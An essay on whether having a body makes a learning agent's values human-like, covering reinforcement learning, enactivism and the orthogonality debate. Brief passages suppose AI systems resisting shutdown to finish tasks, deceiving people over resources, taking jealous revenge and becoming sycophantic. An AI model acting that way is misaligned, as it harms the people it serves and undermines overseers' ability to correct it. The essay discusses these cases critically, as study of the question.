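# Does having a body make a learning agent's values more human-like?

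## What is meant by a body, a learning agent and human-like values

An embodied agent has a body through which it senses and acts on the physical world. From the mid-1980s, the idea of embodiment spread through cognitive science and artificial intelligence, mostly as the thesis that thinking depends on having a body. A narrower thesis concerns values. Its supporters, who include philosophers, neuroscientists and roboticists, expect that a machine that learns through a body and shares our physical needs and dangers will come to want things that humans find acceptable. Opponents answer that values come from built-in drives or training signals, and that a body alone does little to determine them. The question becomes more practical as robots get closer to entering homes. *What "Safe Robot" Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) puts shipments of humanoid robots at roughly 2,500 in 2024 and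 cites a projection of around 82,000 for 2026.

Suppose someone has slipped in the kitchen and cannot get up, and three machines receive the same request to help.

The first agent is a household robot. ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) describes one, the wheeled Stretch 4, which prompts a man with dementia to eat lunch and drink water and spends much of the day on its charger. If someone fell and asked for help, such a robot could drive over, look at them and ask a question. It could also run over their hand, or its battery could die on the way. The second agent is a simulated walker, a jointed figure in a physics program, trained to travel without falling over. The request would have no effect on it unless someone added a person to the simulation and a score for reaching them. The third is a language model, which learned by predicting written text.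 It could not bring the person a phone, but it would probably give the best advice of the three, such as keeping the person still if their neck hurts, finding out whether they hit their head, and calling an ambulance.

We can't yet tell from the story how much each of the three cares about the person on the floor, because the robot may be running a fixed script and the model may be reproducing what people usually write about falls. The three are also less separate than they look. For example, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports a benchmark in which language models control a simulated humanoid through ten household and industrial tasks.

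### Four senses of embodiment

Ziemke (2003), in *What's that Thing Called Embodiment?*, found six notions of embodiment in the literature. The loosest requires only that a system and its surroundings can disturb each other. By that definition, a granite outcrop on the Antarctic tundra is embodied, because the wind wears the rock and the rock bends the wind. Nobody in the dispute about values uses the word this loosely. Most use one of four narrower senses, and people who seem to disagree are often using different ones.

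The most modest sense of "body" is something with sensors and motors. The roboticist Rodney Brooks asked for this much when he argued that an intelligent system needs a physical connection to the world. The philosopher Joe Cruz needs roughly the same thing in *Shared Moral Foundations of Embodied Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which starts from agents that occupy a place in the world, compete for finite resources and have to deal with one another. Ziemke declined to list this sense separately, because it is hard to say what makes something a sensor and not just another channel through which the world disturbs the system. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (Rafiee and Sutton, 2026) leaves open whether a software agent with tools counts as embodied. If having a body requires sensing and acting on the physical world through one's own sensors and movements, a program that only edits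 files doesn't have one, however large its effects.

Other writers call for a human-shaped body. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI, thought a neural network with no up and down or front and back would almost certainly fail to generalise as people do, and would need to be put in a humanoid robot. Researchers built the humanoid robot Cog for similar reasons. A related argument concerns language. If our idea of "grasping" a thought rests on grasping objects, a robot without a gripper may never fully understand it. Ziemke seems right to caution that, although hands and legs may well matter to human-like thinking, pointing to them does not explain why. These arguments are also about concepts, and extending them to values requires the further claim that an agent which cannot form our concepts cannot care about the things they refer to.

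A third group cares more about a body's vulnerability than its shape. A body is vulnerable if damage or depletion reduces the agent's ability to sense, act and keep itself going. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio observe that people define intelligence as achieving goals but forget to ask whose goals they are. They want an agent to have self-preservation as its own goal, based on homeostasis, which means keeping internal quantities such as energy or temperature within the range the body needs. In *Embodiment in multimodal large language models*, Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues (2025) call this internal embodiment and criticize AI research for concentrating on external embodiment, meaning interaction with the surrounding world.

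Accounts of embodiment differ on how vulnerable an agent must be. On a generous reading, a robot with a battery is vulnerable enough. Enactivists, who trace values to an organism's work of staying alive, require autopoiesis, the continual process by which a living system makes and repairs its own parts. Ziemke found no machines in 2003 that were embodied by that standard, though he did not rule out future ones. *Glamour muscles* (2023) reaches a similar verdict. Some robots can deform or re-attach what is left of their bodies to recover a lost behaviour, but they do not grow new structures or secure the conditions for their own continued operation. Being at risk is also different from having a signal for that risk. *Artificial consciousness*, a review of work on ethical machines, recounts Minoru Asada's proposal to give a robot a model of the pain system in the hope that empathy will follow.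 A programmer could connect a pain signal to any event, including ones that do the robot no harm.

Some bodies are simulated and exist only as variables in a program. Cruz accepts these, and in a footnote he treats perceiving and thinking as if embodied as equivalent, for his purposes, to doing so with a real body. *Embodiment and Computational Creativity* (2021) holds that a simulated body can be organism-like in form, but that only a physical system can be embodied as organisms are, because only physical forces pose a real threat to it. So an experiment with a simulated walker can be evidence for or against Cruz's view, while an enactivist can regard it as irrelevant.

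Opponents of the idea that a body makes an agent's values more human-like don't need a particular definition of "body." They often cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that an agent of any level of intelligence could in principle have almost any final goal. Their case is easiest to make when the body is only a set of sensors and motors, and harder when damage to the body would matter to the agent.

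### Where a learning agent's behaviour comes from

A learning agent is a system that changes its behaviour through experience. In reinforcement learning, the standard machine version, the agent has a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation. A reward function scores what happens to the agent, and a learning rule adjusts the policy so that well-scored actions become more frequent. Rogers (2026), in *Google DeepMind wants Gemini to power many different robots*, describes this for robots as letting the machine try a task repeatedly, in the real setting or a digital copy of it. Evolution gave animals innate drives, such as hunger and fear, that motivate them before any learning. A machine's designers supply the equivalent.

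A toy case shows how the parts divide the work. Take two identical wheeled robots, A and B, and a person lying on the floor. Each robot can approach or retreat, and keeps a running score *Q* for each action, starting at 0. When action *a* earns reward *r*, the learning rule is

$$Q(a) \leftarrow Q(a) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl(r - Q(a)\bigr)$$

so the score moves half of the way towards the latest reward. The policy is to take whichever action has the higher score. Robot A gets +1 for moving nearer to the person and −1 for moving away. Robot B gets the reverse.

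Suppose both robots approach the first time. A's score for approaching rises to 0.5, which is higher than its 0 for retreating, so A approaches again and the score rises to 0.75, then 0.875. B's score for approaching falls to −0.5, which is lower than its 0 for retreating, so B retreats, earns +1, and keeps retreating as its score for retreating rises through the same values. A has learned to go to people who fall and B has learned to leave them, although their bodies, learning rule and room are the same.

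The body here contributes wheels, which let the agent approach and retreat, and sensors, which register the distance. But the reward function, which a person wrote, determined whether it approached or retreated. Rafiee and Sutton make the general point that reinforcement learning lets an agent judge how well its behaviour turned out over time, including delayed effects, but the standard for judging still comes from outside the agent.

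Defenders of vulnerable bodies can fairly point out that a body's need to keep itself running rules out some reward functions. A robot rewarded for draining its own battery, for example, would soon stop learning anything. But this need does not rule out B's reward function, because rolling away from a fallen person uses no more charge than rolling towards one.

### Values, knowledge of values, and single acts

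Values are stable preferences that guide an agent's choices across situations. They differ from the reward function, which only shapes them. Robot A might have learned to approach people, or to approach anything lying on the floor. Either value would have led to the same behavior in training, but its response to a dropped coat would show which one it learned.

Values also differ from knowledge about values. The language model in the kitchen can explain why one should help, but a con artist could explain it equally well. Correct answers show that an agent can predict what people approve of, but we have to observe its choices to find out whether this knowledge also guides its actions.

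A single act, good or bad, is also weak evidence of an agent's values. A robot may bring the phone because it scores points for carrying objects. It may also do something terrible because it misunderstands its surroundings, with no change in its preferences. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude language models on six everyday scenarios, once as written hypotheticals and once in control of a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in writing, but one of them, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs with the robot. The researchers had built the scenarios to provoke failures, and they found that the models often failed to understand their surroundings. Better evidence that a robot values the fallen person's welfare would be that it helps when the phone is two rooms away, when nobody is watching,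 and when the trip uses up charge it needs.

### Human-like and human-compatible

The phrase "human values" can express two different hopes. Human-like values resemble those found among humans, including the selfish and cruel ones. Human-compatible values are those that humans can safely live with, whether or not they resemble ours.

Human-like values are not always desirable in a machine. Suppose a care robot has come to want its owner's attention. It hides the phone because the daughter's calls take that attention away, and when she complains, it spoils her next visit. Its jealousy and revenge are recognisably human, but people would not want it in the house. A robot that had no interest in its own survival, never tired of anyone and let people switch it off in the middle of a task would be very strange as a person, but it might be an excellent care robot.

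Cruz lists literal conflict and deception among the ways agents might settle competition for the same scarce thing. He expects embodied machines to vary in their values no more than people do, which still allows for a lot of variation. He also suspects that an "ultramoral" machine would strike us as not quite intelligent. In *Why LLMs are Not Sentient*, Heylighen (2026) agrees that self-maintenance is what makes some states good and others bad for an organism. He concludes that present AI, which lacks it, is easier to align than many people assume. If he is right, a vulnerable body could make a machine's values both more like ours and harder to live with.

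### Necessary, sufficient, or merely helpful

Supporters of embodiment make claims that vary in strength. In *Science Robotics*, Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023) call artificially vulnerable, fully empathic AI "necessary to prevent sociopathic robots". Kadambi and colleagues say that models require internal embodiment for prosocial alignment, but in the next sentence say only that it "may be key" to safer systems.

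| Claim | Content | Evidence that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | No agent without a body has human-like values | One bodiless agent with stable human-like values |
| Sufficiency | Any learning agent with a body develops human-like values | One embodied learning agent that lacks them |
| Contribution | Other things equal, a body makes human-like values likelier or stronger | Controlled comparisons showing no difference, or a difference in the wrong direction |

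Each claim has a twin about human-compatible values, and each changes again with the sense of "body".

Robot B shows that a body with sensors and motors is not sufficient for human-like values, so serious defenders add conditions. Cruz's agents also have general intelligence, depend on collaborators and live in a human culture, and he thinks a shared moral outlook then follows more or less inevitably. This is a much better claim, but including culture makes it difficult to tell how much the body contributes to the result.

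The claim that a body is necessary for human-like values looks easy to refute, since language models are the obvious candidates for a counterexample. A defender can reply that these models get their values from text written by people with bodies. That may be true, but it weakens the claim to requiring a body somewhere in the history of an agent's values, which doesn't help a designer decide whether the next machine needs one. The claim that a body contributes to human-like values is the most plausible of the three, but it takes the most work to test because studying a single agent can't settle it.

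### The ideal test

Write an agent's eventual values as a function of four things, its body *B*, reward function *R*, learning rule *L* and data *D*:

$$V = f(B, R, L, D)$$

A clean experiment would change only *B*. Researchers would take many copies of one untrained agent and randomly assign each a sturdy wheeled robot, a humanoid, a robot whose injuries are permanent, a simulated body or, for comparison, no body at all. They would train every copy with the same reward, rule and data, then see whether the groups choose differently in new situations where helping somebody requires giving something up. With enough copies, this would test all three claims.

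The problem is that *D* depends on *B*, because a body determines what reaches the controller. *The implications of embodiment for behavior and cognition* (2012) stresses that the way a body sits in its environment affects the flow of information as well as the flow of forces. For example, a tall robot and a flat one collect different data from the same kitchen. An experimenter could play the tall robot's recordings to the flat one, but then the flat robot would no longer be learning from its own actions, which was the point of having a body. Alternatively, the experimenter could fix the kitchen and the tasks and let the data differ. That would measure the whole effect of the body, including any effect that works through experience, and this is arguably the effect supporters meant.

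It is also difficult to hold the reward fixed. A penalty for damage has no effect on a machine that cannot be damaged. If designers make the body vulnerable, either they change the reward function to account for damage or the vulnerability does not directly affect the reward.

Robots are still the best way to test the effect of a body, because researchers can alter and monitor them far more easily than animals. Comparisons between species change too much at once, since species differ in innate drives and upbringing as well as anatomy. Language models have the same problem because they differ from people in almost every respect. People with unusual bodies share most of their drives and culture with everyone around them, so they cover only a small part of the possible variation.

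Some recent work comes closer to the ideal test but still falls short. Bhamidipaty and colleagues compared the same trained models with and without a simulated robot. This is a real control, but the models had already acquired whatever values they have before they were given a body. The comparison can show how a body affects the expression of values, but little about how those values form. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2, which Rogers describes, runs machines from two-armed research platforms to the Apollo 2 humanoid. Its developers want skills to carry over from one body to another, so they have good reason to remove the differences that the ideal test would measure. In the Artificial Analysis benchmark, each model practises through its simulated body for five episodes per task and keeps the notes and code it wrote, but the score records only whether the model completed the task.

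## The enactivist argument that values come from staying alive

In the ideal test, an experimenter could change an agent's body and its reward function independently. Enactivists hold that the two are not separate in living things. On their view, an organism has values because it must keep itself alive, and what is good or bad for it follows from the kind of body it is. By this argument, a machine that somebody built and then gave a score to maximise would have no values of its own, however well it behaved.

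Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch introduced the approach in *The Embodied Mind* (1991). They argued that a living thing brings forth, or "enacts", a world that has meaning for it, rather than forming a picture of a ready-made world. De Jaegher and Di Paolo (2007), in *Participatory Sense-Making*, give the example of a sponge, which is soft to a squeezing hand and solid ground to an ant. Not everyone called an enactivist accepts the claim that values come from staying alive. *Living systems*, a critique of the biological branch of enactivism, distinguishes that branch from the work of philosophers such as Susan Hurley and Alva Noë, whom some people call enactivists only because they emphasise the interaction between organism and environment.

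### From metabolism to values

The argument begins with the philosopher Hans Jonas's *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966). An organism, unlike a stone, lasts by replacing its matter. It does not depend on any particular molecules, but it must always obtain more, a condition Jonas called "needful freedom". He concluded that every organism is concerned with its own existence. He reasoned partly from our own case, since we are living bodies with an inner life and are related by evolution to all other organisms. Di Paolo, Rohde and De Jaegher (2007), in *Horizons for the Enactive Mind*, admit that no argument will persuade a reader who does not recognise this concern in their own experience.

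The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela described the cell as autopoietic, or self-producing, because its membrane keeps chemicals close enough together to react, and the reactions produce the material that repairs the membrane. They did not think that this gave a cell purposes, but in 2002 Andreas Weber and Varela argued that it did, combining autopoiesis with ideas from Jonas and Kant.

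Di Paolo and Thompson (2012), in *The Enactive Approach*, turn the idea into a test that a scientist could in principle apply to any system. The scientist interferes with each process in turn and records which others stop. If every process in a group depends on another member and also keeps another member going, the group is operationally closed. It may still need outside support, as a plant needs the sun. Even a simple computer program can be operationally closed, so they also require the processes to be precarious, meaning that each would run down without the rest of the group, whatever outside support remained. A cell's membrane is precarious in this sense, whereas a robot's steel frame will stand for years after the battery dies.

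A cell that meets these conditions might merely be sturdy. Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, therefore added adaptivity, the ability to detect that one's situation is getting worse and act before it becomes fatal. An adaptive organism engages in sense-making, meaning it treats its surroundings as good or bad for its survival. Thompson's *Mind in Life* (2007) builds on this to argue that mind and life are continuous, and that our thinking is an elaborate version of something a cell already does.

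Put together, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. An organism exists only as long as its own activity keeps remaking it.
2. Some conditions are therefore better for it than others, whatever any observer thinks.
3. An adaptive organism registers the difference and acts on it.
4. Acting on that difference is the simplest form of valuing.
5. A system that does not keep itself going has nothing at stake, so it has no values of its own.

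### The bacterium and the sugar

The standard example is a bacterium swimming up a sugar gradient. It swims for a while and changes direction if the concentration falls, so over many turns it ends up where there is more sugar. The sugar is food only because something in the water can break it down and rebuild itself from the products, though its chemical structure would be the same if nothing lived there.

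A sceptic can say that evolution simply connected a sugar sensor to a motor, much as a programmer might make a robot approach people. Experiments can test this, because a plain link from sensor to motor should work the same whether or not the bacterium can use the sugar. Di Paolo and Thompson cite evidence that the response depends on metabolism in some species, contrary to what biologists assumed for decades. Some bacteria ignore chemicals they cannot metabolise, even ones that excite their sensors just as a nutrient does. If researchers block the metabolism of one nutrient, the bacteria stop swimming towards it but still swim towards others. If another usable food is already present, they stop pursuing all the attractants tested. Matthew Egbert and colleagues later built a simulated bacterium whose steering depends on its metabolism, and it reproduced much of this behaviour.

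These results support a link between staying alive and behavior, at least in the species studied. They don't show whether sugar matters to the bacterium in any richer sense. An engineer could make a robot's steering depend on its battery charge, but an enactivist would deny that this makes the robot care about electricity. Di Paolo and Thompson don't count the simulated bacterium as autonomous either, because simulating an autonomous system doesn't make the program autonomous. A programmer can include a quantity that decays, but the program's existence doesn't depend on it.

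Di Paolo and colleagues also count it as sense-making when a bacterium swims up a gradient of saccharin, which does not feed it. The bacterium wrongly treats saccharin as a sign of food. Any account of values must allow for such mistakes, but here the bacterium's evolved receptors explain what it pursues better than its survival does. Di Paolo and colleagues define value by how much a situation helps or threatens a precarious process that sustains itself. That definition covers what is good for an organism, not what it stably prefers, and the two differ whenever the organism wants something that harms it.

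### Why a designer's reward would not be the agent's own

Robots A and B were identical except that one earned points for approaching a fallen person and the other for retreating. A programmer could reverse what either robot learns by changing a plus sign to a minus sign, and nothing in the robot would make the new score a mistake. Nobody can reverse what is good for a bacterium this way. A mutation might make it swim away from sugar, but sugar would still be its food and the mutant would starve. Di Paolo and colleagues similarly argue that a mutation for seeking poison could not make poison good for an organism unless it also made the organism thrive on poison. They conclude that a system whose designer has fixed what it is can only follow that design, however adaptable it looks.

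Enactivists reject built-in values for animals too. This is their response to the objection that evolution is also a designer, since it gave animals hunger and fear. Di Paolo and colleagues describe a patient whose body adapts to a drug until he would die without doses that would kill most people. The drug's value to him has reversed within his lifetime, and no inherited rule specified that change.

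They also ran a simulation to show how a built-in value signal can go wrong. They evolved a two-wheeled agent with two light sensors to drive towards a light and to produce an internal signal that rose as it made progress. The signal went up when the left sensor was active and down when the right one was. This looked absurd, but it worked well because of how the agent drove. The agent approached with the light constantly on its left sensor and flickering in and out of range of the right one, then circled the light with only the left sensor active. When the researchers let the agent's steering change to maximise the signal, it ended up avoiding the light in a large circle, because that produced the highest signal.

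The simulation is deliberately simple, and Di Paolo and colleagues accept that a value signal can keep its meaning if the wiring around it is rigid enough. It still shows that an internal reward may be accurate only while the agent behaves in a certain way, so training on that reward can disrupt the behavior that keeps it accurate. This is a real problem for designers, but it is much weaker as evidence against innate drives, because hungry animals rarely learn behavior that makes them starve.

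The alternative they favour is a simulated agent whose artificial neurons adjust their own connections to keep their activity within a target range. When the experimenters swapped its left and right sensors, the agent at first moved away from the light but gradually returned to approaching it, although it had never met such a swap while evolving. Di Paolo and colleagues take this to mean that light has positive value for the agent. Although the agent recovered this behaviour by itself, its goal of approaching light came from a score that people chose when they bred it.

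Rafiee and Sutton are more sympathetic to reinforcement learning, a field that Sutton helped to found. They distinguish between an agent evaluating its own behaviour and an agent using its own standard to do so. A system trained on labelled examples does neither, because it can only compare its answers with a human's. A controller such as a thermostat can register how far it is from its target at each moment. A reinforcement learner does better, because it judges its behaviour over time and collects its own data by acting. Rafiee and Sutton regard this as partly enactive. They also discuss agents that earn reward for learning itself, such as getting better at predicting the effects of their actions. These agents have more freedom over what to pursue, but a person still chose to reward learning.

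A robot that drives itself to its charger may pass the enactivist test, although enactivists suggest that every robot fails it. The robot needs charge to drive and has to drive to get more charge, so if either process stops for long, the other stops too. This loop looks both closed and precarious, even though the electricity comes from outside, as a plant's sunlight does. An enactivist can answer that the loop covers only the robot's energy, and that somebody else made the wheels and will have to mend them. That answer seems reasonable, but it suggests that autonomy is a matter of degree. Rafiee and Sutton leave open whether self-maintenance in a machine should mean maintaining its battery level, its hardware or its learned competence.

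### Heylighen on robots and language models

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, agrees that values begin with autopoiesis but gives natural selection a much larger role. An animal can't learn to avoid a poison that has already killed it, so organisms evolved internal stand-ins for natural selection, which the psychologist Donald Campbell called vicarious selectors. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before the berry can harm it. Human values rest on a huge number of these mechanisms, from pain and fear to attachment, and we are unaware of most of them.

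Heylighen thinks a robotic body would not give a machine the "inherent values" that organisms have. Apart from its sensors, such a body is hard, inert material that needs only electricity. It has nothing like the hormones, cells and tissues that make an organism sensitive to small changes in its condition. He grants that sensors and motors could give a machine a more realistic grasp of the world. Language models lack even that, and they would do nothing to restore the power if it failed at their data centre. They still absorb human values from human text, but Heylighen calls these "acquired preferences".

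His own definitions somewhat weaken this distinction. He starts by defining values as systematic preferences, and by that definition a model that consistently prefers some answers to others has values, wherever it got them. If he is right, the model still has nothing at stake for itself. That could matter a great deal to whether it can suffer, but it matters less to the person on the kitchen floor, who needs a machine that reliably chooses to help.

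Heylighen thinks it is good news that AI lacks a drive to survive. He argues that competition for resources made organisms selfish and gave social animals a drive for dominance, whereas people select AI for its usefulness, which makes it submissive and even sycophantic. He seems too confident, because an agent with no drive to survive may still resist shutdown if shutdown would stop it from finishing a task. Heylighen replies that no agent could work through the endless list of possible obstacles to its goal, but an agent could recognize shutdown as an obstacle without considering all the others.

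### Making sense together

The argument so far doesn't explain why one organism would care about another. Enactivists approach this through social interaction, which De Jaegher and Di Paolo think can sustain itself. For example, two people meet in a narrow corridor and both step to the same side, then both to the other. Each wants to get past, but their matching steps keep them face to face, so neither person's intentions explain why the encounter continues.

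Judgements can form in the same way. De Jaegher and Di Paolo give an example from a study of video calls. One speaker praises a presentation, hears a pause caused by the slow connection, and tones down the praise. The other speaker, who may have liked the presentation just as much, agrees with the milder opinion. De Jaegher and Di Paolo use the term participatory sense-making for the general process in which people coordinate how they understand things by coordinating what they do, and can reach meanings that neither would have reached alone. Babies appear to notice when this coordination fails. Murray and Trevarthen found in 1985 that babies interacting with their mothers over live video became upset when the picture changed to a recording from earlier in the session, in which the mother was just as expressive but no longer responding to them.

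In *Ethical Know-How*, Varela treated ethics as a skill. He thought a good person mostly sees what a situation calls for and does it, without reasoning from principles. He drew on the Confucian philosopher Mencius, who held that people become virtuous by extending feelings they already have to situations where the right response is less obvious. Colombetti and Torrance, in *Emotion and ethics*, also start from feeling, specifically the ways people feel connected during an encounter, and consider what this implies for ethical theory. Extending feelings is an attractive account of how humans become good, but it requires having those feelings in the first place, and a machine's designers would still have to say where the first ones come from.

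Coordination does not require kindness. De Jaegher and Di Paolo observe that a heated argument can be very well coordinated, and that pendulum clocks on a shared wall synchronize. Their definition of social interaction also requires both parties to be autonomous; if one is not, the other is only using a tool. By that standard, a present-day household robot could not pick up our values through participatory sense-making, because it would first need values of its own.

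### From having values to having ours

If the argument succeeds, every organism has values, including a tapeworm, which makes its own parts, would soon fall apart if it stopped, and thrives at its host's expense. The argument gives no reason yet to expect a living machine's values to be closer to ours than to the tapeworm's. Even a close resemblance to ours would not make the machine's values good, since people with the same metabolism can care about good or bad things. Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, points out that caring is morally neutral, since drug cartels care about their operations as much as Médecins Sans Frontières does.

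The claim that only living things can have values is also less well supported than the claim that living things have them. The bacterium illustrates one way for values to arise. Ruling out all others requires the further premise that nothing can matter to a system that isn't keeping itself going, and enactivists tend to include this premise in their definitions. When Di Paolo and Thompson write that there is no sense-making without a body, they use "body" to mean a system that is autonomous and precarious. Di Paolo and colleagues are more cautious and list the possibility of genuine values without autopoiesis among the remaining mysteries.

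Survival also explains less as values become more sophisticated. Di Paolo and colleagues accept that smoking is not about survival in the way that breathing is, and that the body of someone who has taken an overdose will work to stay alive even though the person has decided to die. In their view, the more steps there are between a need and its satisfaction, the less the body's immediate needs constrain what things can mean. They suggest that other self-sustaining processes, in the nervous system and in social life, generate further values, but they do not know how all of these combine into one self. Virenque and Mossio (2023), in *What is Agency?*, similarly count the transition from agency to cognition among the challenges for theories of this kind. The behaviors we would most want from a household robot, such as helping a stranger, keeping a promise and accepting correction, are all many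 steps removed from metabolism.

Enactivists can reply that similar bodies and shared practices narrow the range of values. Di Paolo and colleagues allow that members of a species share norms, because they are the same kind of system and the same things sustain them. De Jaegher and Di Paolo expect systems with broadly similar properties to coordinate easily. *Enactive Intersubjectivity* describes people understanding one another through bodily resonance, gesture and attunement of feeling, which presumably works best between similar bodies. Shared habits, such as table manners, let even strangers coordinate their behaviour.

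This is plausible, but it changes the claim. Human-like values now depend mainly on a human-like body and a human upbringing, and being alive is necessary but not enough. To support this claim, researchers would need to find that agents' values become more like ours as their bodies do, while their upbringing stays the same. They would also need to raise agents with similar bodies in different cultural practices, to see how much culture alone narrows the range of values. Both tests would have to look at choices in which the agent gives something up. Smooth coordination would not be enough evidence, since two agents can coordinate smoothly while fighting. Innate drives would be the hardest to control for. Animals with bodies like ours have also inherited many drives like ours, so either could explain a match in values, and nobody has yet built a machine that is alive by the enactivists' standard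 and lacks those drives.

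## The argument that shared needs and dangers lead to shared values

Cruz expects machines to acquire values like ours even if they don't make their own parts, as enactivists think living things must. He argues that people developed morality because they have to share scarce things, work together and live among things other people have built, and that a machine in the same position would develop something similar.

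### Cruz's argument and the orthogonality thesis

The argument has four steps:

1. A machine with general intelligence, the open-ended kind that people have, must have a body.
2. A machine with a body has limited resources, needs others in order to do as well as it can, and lives among tools, buildings and customs that others made.
3. Human morality grew out of these same conditions.
4. The machine will therefore share the foundations of our morality, and its values will vary no more than human values do.

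Cruz uses "foundations" to mean something more basic than a moral theory. People have to rank their desires because resources are limited, and they need other people's values to fit with their own because nobody can achieve everything alone. He expects to be able to understand intelligent machines and negotiate with them, much as we do with people from another culture. He does not promise that they will behave well, since people often don't, and he excludes special-purpose devices built for a bad end.

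This argument is directed against the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any final goal could in principle go with any level of intelligence. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) uses "final goal" to mean a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake, and "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A highly intelligent machine could have counting the grains of sand on Boracay as its only final goal. He allows some minor exceptions, such as a very simple system that could not hold a complicated goal, or a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* adds examples of highly intelligent people whose ethics seem to owe little to their intelligence.

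Cruz grants that a genius whose goal is to count sand is logically possible. But he thinks we can infer little from this about the machines people will build, because a body and a culture supply some goals and exclude others before any reasoning starts. Bostrom accepts something similar for living things, and would not be surprised if intelligent aliens cared about food, injury and their offspring, or if a social species resented free-riders, because evolution tends to produce such motives. But he thinks a machine need not care about any of these, and that a sand-counter would be easier to build than a machine with human-like values. The two therefore disagree mainly about how far shared circumstances can produce shared values without a shared evolutionary past.

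Bostrom also predicts some convergence, because agents with very different final goals will want many of the same means, such as resources and their own continued existence. Cruz considers this too limited and predicts that agents will converge on morality itself. But the pressures he describes seem to lead only to the kind of convergence Bostrom describes. Scarcity gives an agent a reason to take account of its competitors, and the usefulness of other agents gives it a reason to cooperate, whatever its final goal. For example, an agent with a body whose only final goal is to count grains of sand would need buckets, permission to use the beach and probably some helpers. It could learn to treat the people involved politely while its final goal stayed the same.

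### How well the steps hold

Cruz draws on research into embodied cognition to argue that intelligence needs a body. A leech's swimming neurons fire too slowly for proper swimming when researchers study them in isolation, but the leech swims well with normal feedback from the water. Navigating a ship depends on instruments and the crew's routines as well as on individual reasoning. These cases concern how animals and people think, and Cruz says the research does not rule out a central reasoner that treats the body and the world as data. It only suggests that evolved minds work differently. He also warns that some of the field's best-known experiments have failed to replicate.

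Language models have made this step harder to defend than it was in 2019, because they can reason and plan across a huge range of subjects without a body. A defender can point out that models still depend on outside software to determine when to start work, when to try again and when the result is good enough, as Shkolnikov (2026) observes in *Artificial Id*. But his remedy is an internal drive, which he thinks a software agent could have. *Glamour muscles* argues that a program unable to move through space might, under the right conditions, be more embodied than a walking robot, because embodiment consists in an agent's continual work on the function and integrity of its own body. Such a program could satisfy the requirement that intelligence needs a body without sharing a physical environment with people.

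Agents without bodies can also face the conditions that are supposed to produce morality. Programs compete for processor time and depend on the people who run them, and language models learn largely from the written record of human culture. If scarcity, cooperation and culture can produce moral foundations, they could presumably do so in a program. Nor does having a body guarantee that an agent depends on others. A household robot needs somebody to repair it, but a group of robots with their own workshop might not need outside help. By Cruz's own reasoning, an agent that needs others less is under less pressure to share their values.

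Even when all the conditions hold, they seem to create the problem that morality addresses rather than any particular solution. Suppose the household robot is almost out of charge, the person on the floor has a phone that is also nearly flat, and the kitchen has one working socket. The robot could wait, take turns, unplug the phone, or tell the person that the phone is already charged. Cruz allows for such conflict and deception, but his point is that every option requires one agent to reckon with another, which raises questions of fairness and retribution. That is true, but a robot that lies about the phone has also reckoned with the person, so reckoning with others does not ensure that it will treat them fairly.

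Cruz's best example is the dog. He ranks dogs second only to humans in open-ended intelligence, ahead of bonobos and dolphins, because they respond to our emotions, are comfortable in our buildings and treat people as the most important things around. Dogs have very different bodies from ours, so the example suggests that a shared social life matters more than a similar shape. But it doesn't show what a shared life can do by itself, because Cruz attributes the dog's place among us to natural selection together with massive artificial selection. Nobody knows how a wolf-like animal would have turned out if it had lived with people but not been bred by them.

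Cruz also compares his view with moral foundations theory, a psychological theory that traces compassion to the evolution of parental care. Engineers don't need to build machines that start out helpless and require parents, so Cruz allows that machines may not share that theory's foundations. He relies instead on his own, which he considers more basic. This is a large concession, because the person on the floor needs compassion from the robot most of all, and an agent could presumably deal competently with scarcity and cooperation without it.

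### Whether an alien mind would count as intelligent

Cruz argues against the possibility of a brilliant machine with alien goals. He says an intelligence too different from ours "will not seem like intelligence to us", and he would call such a machine clever in the way some animals are clever. He also describes the shared moral outlook of people and machines as a kind of conceptual inevitability.

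If being "intelligent" partly means fitting into human moral life, then no machine with alien values counts as intelligent, and the thesis is true by definition. It also no longer contradicts Bostrom, who uses the word only for skill at reaching goals. A machine that could outplan every human and whose goal was to count grains of sand would be no safer under a definition that excluded it.

More charitably, the argument is a prediction about what people will build. Developers want machines that strike people as intelligent, so they might discard any that seem "off". Cruz thinks this could happen to machines whose moral judgements involve no bodily reaction such as disgust, and even to perfectly moral machines, which would lack a normal amount of selfishness. He may be right, but developers and their customers would then be selecting machines for how they seem, so a machine that was good at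 acting could pass with or without a body.

### Machines with something to lose

Cruz's argument requires only that a machine share our circumstances. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio propose building machines that those circumstances can also harm. They start from the role of homeostasis in organisms with minds, where feelings express how well it is going and help to regulate behaviour. A machine with a similar process might, under certain conditions, acquire its own source of motivation and a way to evaluate what it does.

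They propose using soft robotics to build the body. The news site ScienceAlert quotes them as starting, paradoxically, by "introducing vulnerability" where other engineers might add armour or processing power. A robot that senses touch and pressure could also detect dangers to itself. They expect the goals and values of a robot concerned with its survival to be "organically discovered" (quoted on the website Mind Matters, 2020).

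In reinforcement learning, for example, a robot could have a target charge of 80% and earn one point for each percentage point it moves closer to that target. Charging from 40% to 60% would then earn 20 points. The designer doesn't have to write separate rewards for finding sockets, remembering where they are or avoiding long detours, because the robot can learn to do these things from their effect on its charge. To that extent, it does discover its own goals. But somebody still chose what to regulate and the target level, and the reward doesn't take the person on the floor into account.

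Man and Damasio think a vulnerable robot with its own interests would be safe provided it also had empathy. They do not claim that vulnerability alone would be enough. They offer two rules, "feel good" and "feel empathy". SelfAwarePatterns' blog post *Add feelings to AI to achieve general intelligence* (2019) quotes this answer to the worry that such a machine could be dangerous.

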